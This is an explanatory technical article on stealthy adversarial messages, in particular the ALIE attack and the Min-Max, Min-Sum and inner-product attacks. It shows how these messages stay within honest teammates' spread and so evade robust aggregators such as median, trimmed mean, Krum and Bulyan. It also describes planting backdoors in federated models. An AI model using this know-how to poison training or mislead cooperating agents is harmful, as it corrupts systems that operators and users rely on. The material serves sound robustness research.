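# Stealthy adversarial messages that stay within the spread of honest teammates' messages

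## How teammates' messages are pooled and filtered

Robots and software agents that work as a team often have to act on each other's messages because each sees only part of the situation. Each agent combines the messages it receives into a single summary, then chooses its next action from that summary and its own observation. An attacker who controls one or two teammates can use their messages to mislead the rest. Crude lies are fairly easy to handle because they stand out from the other messages, and several well-studied filters discard them or limit their effect. A stealthy adversarial message evades these filters by staying within the range of values that honest teammates send. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced the best-known method for constructing such messages, usually called ALIE, as an attack on the training of machine-learning models. How much harm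 the same idea can do to a team in operation depends first on how the team pools its messages and how much its honest members already disagree.

### Communication in a cooperative team

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn reward in a shared environment. In a cooperative task, they all work for the team's reward. Each agent can usually sense only part of the environment (partial observability). *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) describes messages as a way to give each agent a broader view.

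Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, describe the process in a form that fits most such systems. At each time step, agent $i$ encodes its observation $o_i$ as a message vector $m_i$, a list of real numbers, and sends it to every agent in range. A receiver passes its own observation and the incoming messages through an aggregation function, or aggregator, which includes any filter. A policy function then turns the result into an action.

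The simplest aggregator is the average. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, built an influential early system, CommNet, in which each of $J$ agents receives the mean of the vectors $h$ that the other agents send:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}$$

The agents learn in training what the vectors should contain. In a simulated traffic junction where each car saw only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it, adding communication through CommNet to the same type of network cut the share of runs with at least one collision from 20.6% to 2.2%.

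*A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) sorts existing systems into those that string messages together, those that average or sum them with equal weight, and those that weight them unequally, often by attention (a learned score for how relevant each message is). The last group is the largest in the survey, but plain averages are still in use. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) compared averaging with attention on three battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft. Averaging did about as well as attention in two of them, provided the agents relayed messages over enough rounds, and worse in the third, which was harder.

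### One extreme message against an average

Suppose six robots are chasing a target. The sixth cannot see it, so the other five each send a message vector of two numbers, the target's position in metres east and north of a marker. Four of them are honest and send (9.7, 4.2), (9.9, 3.8), (10.1, 4.1) and (10.3, 3.9), with a mean of (10.0, 4.0). The fifth is compromised, and an attacker chooses the messages it sends. The distributed-computing literature calls such a participant Byzantine. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an aggregation rule built for a similar engineering problem, in which robots estimate a target's state while adversarial robots inject arbitrary estimates.

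If the compromised robot sends (60, 4.0), the average of the five messages jumps to (20, 4.0) and the receiver drives ten metres too far east. The attacker can also aim precisely. With $n$ messages, an attacker who wants the average to equal some vector $U$ has the compromised robot send

$$m_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} m_i$$

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that the same trick works against every weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights, so a single compromised sender can force any output. An attacker that doesn't know the other messages can't use the formula, but it can still push the average as far as it wants, with less accuracy. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) points out that a false message is also worse than a missing one, because it misdirects the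 receiver rather than just withholding information, and can distort how the receiver reads later messages.

Most of the remedies come from federated learning, where many devices, such as phones, train one shared model without sharing their data. In each round, every device uses its data to compute an update, usually a gradient (a list of numbers showing which direction to adjust each of the model's parameters), and a central server averages the updates. Like the sixth robot, the server has to combine lists of numbers from senders it cannot check.

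Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, treat both problems as the statistical problem of estimating the mean of the honest vectors without knowing which ones are honest. They show that no aggregator can keep its error within a fixed multiple of the honest vectors' variation unless $n > 2f$, where $n$ is the number of senders and $f$ is the number compromised. Once half the senders are compromised, they can form a cluster as large as the honest one, and the aggregator can't tell from the vectors which cluster is honest.

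### Four filters

Two of the standard filters treat each coordinate separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define the coordinate-wise median as the vector whose $k$-th entry is the middle value of the senders' $k$-th entries:

$$\mathrm{med}_k = \mathrm{median}(m_{1,k}, \dots, m_{n,k})$$

The median of the five eastings 9.7, 9.9, 10.1, 10.3 and 60 is 10.1, and it would be the same if the last number were 6,000. While fewer than half the senders are compromised, the median stays within the range of the honest values, but it can still be a value from a compromised sender. The median northing here is 4.0, which came from the compromised robot and happens to do no harm.

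The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest:

$$\mathrm{trim}_k = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i \in U_k} m_{i,k}$$

where $U_k$ holds the senders that survive the trimming in coordinate $k$. With $f = 1$ the eastings 9.9, 10.1 and 10.3 remain, and their average is again 10.1. This rule also works for any $f$ below half of $n$. If it drops two values from each end of five, only the median remains.

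Control engineers also use the trimmed mean. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) traces it to algorithms for "approximate agreement" among networked machines. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) uses a variant in which each robot compares its neighbours' values with its own and discards up to $F$ above and up to $F$ below. Because robots in such a network receive values only from their neighbours, the guarantee depends on sufficiently redundant links as well as on how many robots across the team are compromised. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) lists methods that use trimmed means in multi-agent reinforcement learning, but they apply them to the parameters that agents exchange while learning rather than to messages pooled when agents act.

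Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole vectors. It gives each message a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, a set written $N_i$ here:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert m_i - m_j \rVert^2$$

and outputs the one message with the lowest score. With five senders and $f = 1$, each score covers two neighbours. The honest message (10.1, 4.1) wins with a score of 0.21, while (60, 4.0) scores about 4,960. The restriction to near neighbours matters. If the score covered all the other messages, two colluding senders could beat it: one sends something absurdly distant, which drags the centre of all the messages away from the honest group, and the other sends a vector at that new centre and wins.

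Krum's proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, which is slightly stricter than an honest majority. Baruch and colleagues list Krum as tolerating any $f < n/2$. This slightly overstates what the original version tolerates, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives an adapted rule that does reach that bound. Practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring messages.

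Krum has a weakness when vectors are long. An attacker can put a large error into one coordinate out of thousands and barely change the overall distance. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan in response. Bulyan first runs Krum, sets the winner aside, runs Krum again on what remains, and repeats until it has a selection of $n - 2f$ messages. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the $n - 4f$ selected values closest to the median of the selection:

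$$\mathrm{bulyan}_k = \frac{1}{n-4f}\sum_{i \in B_k} m_{i,k}$$

with $B_k$ the senders of those values. The second step catches the single wild coordinate that the first step may have let through. The price is a larger team, because Bulyan requires $n \geq 4f + 3$. Five reporting robots are too few for it. With seven it can handle one compromised sender, selecting five messages and averaging three values per coordinate.

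The largest number of compromised senders that each rule tolerates by design grows with the team as follows.

| Senders | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 15 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

### Honest spread

"Tolerates" has a limited meaning in that table, because none of these rules guarantees a pooled value equal to the honest mean. The proof for Krum covers the case where Krum picks a compromised message, and it bounds that message's distance from the truth using only the distances between honest messages. The more the honest senders disagree, the further from the truth an accepted compromised message can be.

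The quantity that matters is therefore the honest spread, meaning how much honest senders' messages differ from one another at one time step. A natural measure is the standard deviation in each coordinate,

$$\sigma_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} (m_{i,k} - \mu_k)^2}$$

with $\mu_k$ the honest mean. For the four honest robots it comes to about 0.22 metres east and 0.16 metres north.

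Some of this spread is sensor noise, since two identical cameras will place the same target in slightly different spots. Differences in viewpoint add more, and a robot that looks at the target from behind a wall may honestly report something quite different from its teammates. Mitchell and colleagues build their filter on the fact that nearby agents observe overlapping parts of the world, so their messages should agree more than those of agents far apart.

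Messages can vary most when teammates have different roles or information, and an outlying message may then be the valuable one. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, studied language-model agents that each hold a different piece of the evidence. They note that an honest agent can be an outlier precisely because it saw something the others did not. The same problem may also arise in CommNet, where Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that most message vectors sent by cars in their traffic junction were close to zero, with a few distinct clusters besides. A median over such messages would probably be near zero and lose whatever the few informative cars had sent. To keep those messages, a team designer has to let the filter accept a wider range, which an attacker can also use.

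All four filters rely on the assumption that a message harmful enough to matter will lie far from the honest ones. Baruch and colleagues found this assumption throughout the earlier literature on attacks and defences, where researchers took for granted that an attacker must make a large change to at least one parameter. However, Yin and colleagues had already warned that moderate false values are hard to detect and can still cause a significant loss.

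The robot example gives reason to doubt the assumption. Suppose the compromised robot sends (10.3, 4.0), an easting that one honest robot also reported. The median and the trimmed mean both return (10.1, 4.0), exactly as they did when it sent 60, so the moderate message affects these two filters as much as the extreme one did. Krum does worse, because the false message now has the lowest score of the five, 0.06, and Krum outputs it unchanged. The resulting error of 0.3 metres may not matter to a robot that only needs to drive in roughly the right direction, but it may change which side of an obstacle a robot chooses.

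### What the attacker can do and what it wants

The attacker here acts at execution time, after the agents have finished learning and their policies are fixed. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, define its strength formally. In a team of $N$ agents, each receives $N - 1$ messages, and the attacker controls fewer than half of them. For the sixth robot, that means at most two of the five. They consider this limit realistic because taking over each sender or channel takes resources, and taking over most of them would probably attract notice. Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more. Blanchard and colleagues assume that it sees every honest message and knows the aggregator, and that compromised senders can collude. Baruch and colleagues showed that an attacker can succeed with much less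 knowledge, by estimating the honest mean and spread from the data of the senders it already controls.

The attacker wants the team to fail at its task, without the receiver discarding the attacker's messages or flagging their sender. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) calls these the twin goals of affecting the target system and avoiding detection. Messages suit this purpose better than actions do. Sun and colleagues observe that a teammate whose actions an attacker has altered performs visibly badly, whereas one that sends false messages can otherwise behave normally.

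Mitchell and colleagues rank hostile or broken senders by how much they know. A faulty sender has no goal. A naive one manipulates its teammates without considering that they might check its messages. A cautious one expects a check but does not know which, so it keeps its messages in-distribution, meaning within the range that cooperative agents normally send. An omniscient one knows the exact check and optimises against it. An in-distribution message need not be close to what the compromised robot would honestly have sent. For example, a robot that saw the target at 9.7 metres and reports 10.3 has changed its own message by 0.6 metres, but the message still looks ordinary beside those of its teammates.

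Someone who intercepts the radio link between two honest robots can also alter a message in transit, and the sixth robot then pools the same false numbers it would get from a compromised sender. The two attacks need different remedies. To detect tampering in transit, Brito and Baquero attached a keyed checksum to each package of internal memory that one language-model agent passed to another. The check accepted all 774 honest packages and rejected all 295 altered ones. A compromised agent's false package still passes, because the agent attaches a valid checksum to it.

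Lee and Panagou make the same distinction in multi-agent learning, between attacks on the links and attacks on the agents. If only the links are under attack, neighbours can relay second copies of each message for agents to compare. Lee and Panagou prove that, with enough redundancy in the network and under simplifying assumptions about how the agents represent value, learning reaches the same result as it would without the attack. They also cite a result that learning the optimal policies is in general impossible when the agents themselves may be compromised.

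## How the federated-learning attack chooses its shift

In the robot example, the false easting of 10.3 metres was a guess that happened to work. ALIE calculates its shift instead. Baruch and colleagues designed it for training a shared model, where the senders are called workers and each returns its updated parameters to the server every round. The attacker wants its workers to send a vector as far from the honest mean as the server's filter will accept. It also wants one method for all filters, because it may not know which one the server uses.

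### From the normal table to z

The attacker first estimates the honest mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in each coordinate from the vectors its $f$ compromised workers would have sent without the attack. These estimates are accurate enough if those workers' data resemble the other workers' data. With 24 compromised workers and normally distributed values, the estimate of $\sigma_k$ is typically off by about 15%, and the estimate of $\mu_k$ by about a fifth of $\sigma_k$.

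Next it works out how much help it needs from honest workers. The median lands on the attacker's value if a majority of workers report that value or something beyond it. The compromised workers supply $f$ of that majority. The remaining

$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - f$$

have to be honest workers whose values happen to lie further out. Baruch and colleagues write that the attacker must "seduce" these workers, but it never contacts them. They are ordinary workers whose noise pointed the attacker's way in that round.

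If honest values follow a normal distribution, a share $1 - \Phi(z)$ of them lies more than $z$ standard deviations above the mean, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal function found in statistical tables. The attacker takes the largest $z$ that still leaves $s$ honest workers, on average, beyond its own value:

$$\Phi(z) \leq \frac{n - f - s}{n - f}$$

All the compromised workers then send the same vector, with entries $\mu_k + z\sigma_k$. Many later papers subtract the shift instead, which is equally stealthy because the normal distribution is symmetric.

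The 2019 preprint works through a case with 50 workers, 24 of them compromised. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest workers whose values lie beyond its own. The preprint then divides by all 50 workers, getting 48/50 = 0.96 and $z = 1.75$. This looks like a mistake, because the 24 compromised workers all send the same value and so cannot be in the tail beyond it. Dividing by the 26 honest workers instead gives 24/26 = 0.923 and a $z$ of about 1.43. A reviewer of Baruch and colleagues' NeurIPS submission wrote the condition with honest workers only. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) give an equivalent formula when they describe the attack in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, so the published NeurIPS version probably has it too.

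In this example the correction has less effect than the gap between the two values of $z$ suggests. Of 26 honest workers, on average one lies beyond 1.75 standard deviations and two lie beyond 1.43. The chance that at least two do so in a given coordinate is about 28% for the larger shift and 60% for the smaller, so neither shift gives the attacker the "high probability" of setting the median claimed in the preprint. Failing to set the median weakens the attack only slightly, because when too few honest values lie beyond the attacker's, the median falls on or next to the highest honest values, which are usually close to the attacker's.

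The correction matters more when the attacker controls fewer workers. With 12 compromised out of 51, the attacker needs 14 honest workers beyond its value, and $z$ falls to 0.60 by the preprint's formula and 0.36 by the corrected one. Larger teams also allow a larger $z$. An attacker with 499 of 1,000 workers still needs only two honest ones, and the second most extreme of the 501 honest workers will be far from the mean, so $z$ rises to about 2.65.

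### Why a small shift can harm training

A small shift can reverse the sign of an entry in a gradient. Suppose the honest gradients in one coordinate have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the attacker subtracts half a standard deviation from the mean to get −0.05. If the aggregator outputs that value, the parameter moves the wrong way. Xu and colleagues show that, for a positive mean, a shift of $z$ standard deviations flips the sign when $z > \mu_k / \sigma_k$. They note that in the 2019 experiments, standard deviations were larger than the corresponding means, so a small $z$ reverses many coordinates.

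Plain averaging multiplies the shift by the compromised share of workers, $f/n$, so the attacker needs $z > n\mu_k / (f\sigma_k)$ to flip a sign. With a fifth of the workers compromised, the required shift is five times what it would be without this dilution, or 1.67 standard deviations in the example instead of 0.33.

The attack also repeats its shift every round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) attributes the attack's success to perturbations that are too small to notice in one round but accumulate over many. Honest noise changes direction from round to round and largely cancels. An average over 50 honest workers has a random error of about 0.14 standard deviations per round, which grows to about 1.4 over 100 rounds, whereas a steady shift of 0.2 grows to 20. Real drift is smaller because later gradients push the model back, but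 it does not disappear. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds, some training problems retain an error however long training runs. This error is at least proportional to the compromised share and to the variance of the honest gradients.

### The 2019 experiments

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on two image-recognition tasks. They trained a small network with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a network with about a million parameters on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They split the training data among 51 workers. Without an attack, the models reached 96.1% accuracy on MNIST and 59.6% on CIFAR10, which is low for that dataset because the network was simple.

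To find how large the shift had to be, they first made every worker shift every parameter by the same number of standard deviations, with no filter on the server. The models' best accuracies were as follows.

| Shift (standard deviations) | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

No real attacker controls every worker, but the test shows how much accuracy falls when the pooled value is wrong by a known amount in every coordinate. A shift of half a standard deviation halved accuracy on CIFAR10. Accuracy fell less on MNIST, which Baruch and colleagues attribute to the task being easy. On an easy task, workers' updates soon point in similar directions, so their spread is small and a shift measured in standard deviations is small too.

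In the main CIFAR10 run, 20% of the workers were compromised and shifted their values by one standard deviation. The reported accuracy drops were 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with the trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging. These must be relative drops, since the model's accuracy without the attack was only 59.6%, so the remaining accuracies were roughly 20%, 29%, 33% and 43%. The accuracy with Krum is close to the 20.9% the model reached when all the workers shifted their values by one standard deviation, as one would expect if Krum picked the attacker's vector in nearly every round.

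Plain averaging did best because it keeps all the honest values. Ten vectors shifted by one standard deviation among 51 move the average by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The filters discard honest values and keep the attacker's, so the average shifts more. The trimmed mean in these experiments is a variant that keeps the $n - 2f$ values closest to the median, here 31 of them. Ten identical values one standard deviation above the mean pull the median upwards. The 31 values closest to it then include all ten of the attacker's, and most of the discarded values come from the low end. Bulyan discards even more values, averaging only 11 in its last step. The shifts below come from a rough calculation that assumes the honest values are normally distributed and Bulyan's selection contains all ten malicious vectors.

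| Aggregator | Shift of the pooled value (standard deviations, rough) | Reported drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.2 | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5 | 45% |
| Bulyan | 0.8 | 52% |
| Krum | 1.0 | 66% |

The order is the same in both columns. In an MNIST run with 12 compromised workers and $z = 1.5$, Krum again did worst, then Bulyan, then the trimmed mean, and averaging did best. Averaging is still unsafe, because a single worker can ruin the result by sending an extreme value. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker unsure of the server's rule could have one worker send such a value and the others use ALIE.

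The attack also worked with fewer workers, as compromising only 5% of them cut Krum's accuracy on CIFAR10 by 33%, and compromising 10% caused serious damage under every filter. In the abstract of the published version, Baruch and colleagues summarize the result as a 50% loss of accuracy with less than a quarter of the workers colluding.

An attacker with a more specific goal than failure can choose a different shift for each coordinate. Baruch and colleagues used this to plant backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger the attacker picks. The attacker trains a model that responds to the trigger, then clips each parameter to the band $\mu_k \pm z\sigma_k$. With 12 of 51 workers compromised and $z$ at only 0.2, MNIST models trained with each of the three filters gave the attacker's answer at least 99.9% of the time when a picture had a bright square in the corner. Accuracy on ordinary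 pictures fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR10, the trigger worked 81% to 95% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 4 to 8 points. With averaging instead of a filter, the trigger worked only 37% of the time on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR10.

One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the paper showed anything more than that defences fail outside their own assumptions, since their guarantees depend on honest workers not varying too much. That is logically fair, but the experiments show that quite ordinary training runs fall outside those assumptions. Another reviewer noted that the paper did not say whether the 12 compromised workers in the experiments knew the honest workers' data. If they did, the runs would not support the claim that the attack needs no such knowledge. Later papers differ on how much knowledge ALIE assumes the attacker has. A third reviewer criticised the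 small datasets and single fixed setup.

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) repeated the setup with 24 compromised workers out of 50 and a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations, and reports a result similar to the original. It ranks ALIE as the hardest of the earlier attacks.

### Why distance filters accept the shifted vector

Krum should, in principle, do better than a coordinate-wise rule, because it compares whole vectors and a shift in every coordinate adds up. But so does honest noise. Suppose vectors have $d$ coordinates, and honest values vary independently in each with standard deviation $s$. Two honest vectors $m_i$ and $m_j$ each carry their own noise, so their expected squared distance is

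$$\mathbb{E}\lVert m_i - m_j \rVert^2 = 2ds^2$$

The attacker's vector $a$ has no noise of its own, just the shift $zs$ in each coordinate. Its expected squared distance from an honest vector is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert a - m_i \rVert^2 = (1 + z^2)\,ds^2$$

For any $z$ below 1, the attacker's vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another. At $z = 0.5$, its squared distance to an honest vector is $1.25ds^2$, while the squared distance between two honest vectors is $2ds^2$. A distance cutoff tight enough to reject the attacker's vector would also reject typical honest vectors.

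When vectors are long, chance has little influence on which sender looks most central. In the CIFAR10 network, which has a million parameters, the squared distance between two honest vectors would vary by only about 0.14% under these assumptions. Chance has far more influence when a message contains only two numbers.

Xu and colleagues proved that if $z$ is small enough, the malicious gradient is closer to the true average than some honest gradient is, and also points in a more similar direction. A filter that compares angles instead of distances therefore has the same problem.

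Sending several copies helps the attacker further against Krum, which adds up the squared distances to a vector's $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours. Each of $f$ identical vectors has $f - 1$ neighbours at distance zero, so only $n - 2f - 1$ honest neighbours count towards its score. When $z$ is above 1, an honest vector's nearest neighbours are other honest vectors, and the attacker still gets the lower score as long as

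$$(n - 2f - 1)(1 + z^2) < 2(n - f - 2)$$

With 10 compromised workers out of 51, the simple model allows any $z$ up to about 1.26, which covers the value used in the CIFAR10 run. With 12, the limit is about 1.36. Krum still picked the malicious vector in the MNIST run at $z = 1.5$, so the model understates the danger there. The model treats parameters as independent and equally noisy, which real parameters are not.

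### Searching for the largest shift: Min-Max and Min-Sum

ALIE gets its shift from a count of workers and a normal table, and never checks how far apart the honest vectors actually are. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, proposed two attacks that do. Both start from the honest mean $\mu$, fix a harmful direction $p$, and send

$$a = \mu + \gamma p$$

with the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies a constraint. Min-Max requires that the malicious vector be no further from any honest vector than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other:

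$$\max_i \lVert a - m_i \rVert \leq \max_{i,j} \lVert m_i - m_j \rVert$$

Min-Sum limits the total instead. The sum of squared distances from the malicious vector to all the honest ones may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest vector:

$$\sum_i \lVert a - m_i \rVert^2 \leq \max_i \sum_j \lVert m_i - m_j \rVert^2$$

For the four honest robots, whose mean easting is 10.0, an attacker pushing due east would report 10.34 under Min-Max and 10.36 under Min-Sum. Both values are slightly beyond the largest honest easting, 10.3. The rules permit this because they limit only distances.

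For long vectors with independent, equal noise, both constraints reduce to roughly $1 + \gamma^2 \leq 2$ when $p$ is one standard deviation in each coordinate. They therefore allow a shift of about one standard deviation no matter how few workers are compromised, whereas ALIE's formula would allow a much smaller shift if the attacker controlled a fifth of the workers. One unusual honest vector loosens Min-Max further because it increases the largest distance between honest vectors.

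Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also distinguished between an attacker's knowledge of the honest updates and its knowledge of the server's aggregator. When the attacker could not see the honest updates, ALIE reduced accuracy on CIFAR10 by 30.0%. Their own attacks reduced it by 44.5% without knowledge of the aggregator and by 45.6% with it. Knowing the aggregator helped very little in that test, which fits the idea that the popular aggregators share one weakness. They describe ALIE as assuming full knowledge of the honest gradients, although Baruch and colleagues presented it as an attack that does not need that knowledge.

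Xu and colleagues compared the three attacks on a stronger CIFAR10 model, with 10 compromised workers out of 50. They set ALIE's $z$ to 0.3 and used the standard deviations as the direction for Min-Max and Min-Sum. The table gives the best accuracy reached during training.

| Aggregator | No attack | ALIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 93.2% | 55.9% | 23.8% | 18.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 93.2% | 43.8% | 24.8% | 23.4% |
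| Median | 74.2% | 27.4% | 20.5% | 22.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 93.1% | 42.6% | 21.2% | 38.2% |
| Bulyan | 92.8% | 74.5% | 29.9% | 37.8% |

Averaging again beat the trimmed mean, the median and Multi-Krum under ALIE, but this time Bulyan beat averaging. Averaging lost its advantage under Min-Max and Min-Sum. With averaging under ALIE, ten of the 50 workers used a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, which moved the average by only 0.06 standard deviations per round, but the model still lost 37 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy on the easier MNIST task held up better against ALIE, at 94.5% under the trimmed mean and 98.9% under Bulyan, but Min-Max reduced these to 34.5% and 52.5%.

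### Inner-product manipulation

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) focuses on the direction of the pooled gradient. Gradient descent makes progress only if the pooled gradient points broadly the same way as the true one, that is, if their inner product is positive. A bound on the distance between them does not ensure this, because when the true gradient is short, as it is late in training, a vector can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

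The attack sends $-\epsilon$ times the honest mean. A large $\epsilon$ works against the median. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and the malicious values are −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, an honest value with the wrong sign. Xie and colleagues proved that an attacker one worker short of a majority can reverse the expected median whenever the true gradient is smaller than $\sigma / \sqrt{n - f - 1}$ in every coordinate. With 12 compromised workers out of 25, that threshold is about 0.29 standard deviations.

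Against Krum, the attack needs a small $\epsilon$. The malicious vectors are then just on the wrong side of zero, close to one another and not far from the honest vectors, so one of them can get the lowest score. The proof for Krum requires many honest workers when $\epsilon$ is small, more than 52 for $\epsilon = 0.5$.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes ALIE and inner-product manipulation in the same form, as the honest mean plus a multiple of some direction. The direction is the negative standard deviation for ALIE and the negative mean for inner-product manipulation. ALIE's shift therefore scales with how much the honest senders disagree, but inner-product manipulation blends in only when the mean is small compared with the noise.

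### Later tests and the case against Min-Max

Both attacks are still standard tests for new training methods. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) uses them against workers that send only some of their coordinates to save bandwidth, and *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) includes them among its four attacks. Both papers let the attacker see every honest message, so they test the shift itself, not how well the attacker can estimate it.

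Researchers often ignore the formula for $z$. *FedSECA* (2024) found the value computed from the number of workers ineffective in a cross-silo setting, where a moderate number of organisations take part in every round. It instead used a value slightly above 1, chosen by how much damage it did without a defence. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) used 1.5 with 30% of the workers compromised, and reported significant drops in accuracy on MNIST for the trimmed mean and Krum. The table compares several choices with the values the honest-only formula would give.

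| Test | Compromised workers | $z$ used | $z$ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch and colleagues, MNIST | 12 of 51 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| Baruch and colleagues, CIFAR10 | about 10 of 51 | 1 | 0.28 |
| *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* | 24 of 50 | about 1.5 | 1.43 |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 of 50 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* | 30% | 1.5 | about 0.57 |

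The formula calculates only how far out the attacker's value can be and still become the median. A value beyond that limit can still move a trimmed mean or be selected by Krum, so larger shifts are also valid attacks. However, they are less well hidden, and results obtained with a shift of 1.5 are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a shift of 0.3.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection to Min-Max and Min-Sum in *FedReview*. In most earlier tests, workers sent single gradients or the result of very brief training, but in practical federated learning a worker may pass over its data several times before it reports. When Zheng and colleagues used five passes on the Purchase-100 and EMNIST datasets, Min-Max did little harm even with no defence on the server.

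Their explanation starts from the usual choice of direction, straight against the honest mean. The malicious update is then just the mean multiplied by $-\lambda$, with

$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{\lVert \mu \rVert} - 1$$

On Purchase-100, $\lambda$ moved between −1 and 2 during training, and separate tests showed that it had to exceed 2 to do real damage. This is plausible given how averaging works. With a fifth of the workers compromised, $\lambda$ has to reach 4 to cancel the honest workers' progress, and at 2 the model still moves in the right direction at 40% of its normal speed. When $\lambda$ is negative, the malicious update also points in the right direction.

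The likely reason is that longer local training gives workers more time to move in a shared direction. The mean grows relative to the spread, so a shift limited by the spread becomes too small to matter. This would also reconcile the objection with the heavy losses Xu and colleagues measured, since their workers took one local step per round and their attacks pushed along the standard deviations instead of against the mean.

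The filters remain vulnerable despite this objection. Zheng and colleagues found that reversing the mean with a larger factor still reduced accuracy substantially when the server used robust aggregation, so Min-Max's limit on the shift was stricter than necessary. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) observe in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the real impact of such attacks on production federated learning is not fully understood.

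## How far an accepted message can move the pooled value

A message that gets past the filter does harm only by moving the value the receiver acts on. Teams of robots or software agents often pool so few messages that the effect can be calculated by hand.

### A hidden message and an extreme one

Four honest senders report 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, which have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.158. An attacker controls a fifth sender and wants the receiver to end up with too high a value. The attacker can send 1.15, which is less than one standard deviation above the honest mean. It can also copy the highest honest value, 1.2, or send 100.

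| Aggregator | Attacker sends 1.15 | Attacker sends 1.2 | Attacker sends 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.03 | 1.04 | 20.8 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean (one dropped at each end) | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Krum | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.9 or 1.1 |

The median is the same in every column, because any value above 1.1 leaves 1.1 in the middle. Staying within the honest spread therefore doesn't reduce the attacker's effect on the median. Against the trimmed mean, sending 100 does slightly more harm than sending 1.15, because the rule drops 100 instead of the honest 1.2. The attacker can get the same effect by sending 1.2.

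Against Krum, an adversarial message close to the honest ones can cause a larger error than an extreme one. Krum never picks a message of 100 and returns 0.9 or 1.1, which have equal scores, so the error is only 0.1. A message of 1.15 lies between two honest ones and gets the lowest score, so Krum outputs it. Copying the honest 1.2 raises the error to 0.2, or 1.26 standard deviations, because the two identical messages are each other's nearest neighbours. Sending a higher value does not increase the error further, because Krum outputs the honest 1.2 for messages between 1.2 and 1.4 and returns to 0.9 or 1.1 for messages above 1.4.

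Of the four rules, only plain averaging gives the attacker a reason to send an extreme value. But it is the most accurate of the four against messages that stay within the honest spread, as it was in ALIE's CIFAR10 runs.

### The robustness coefficient

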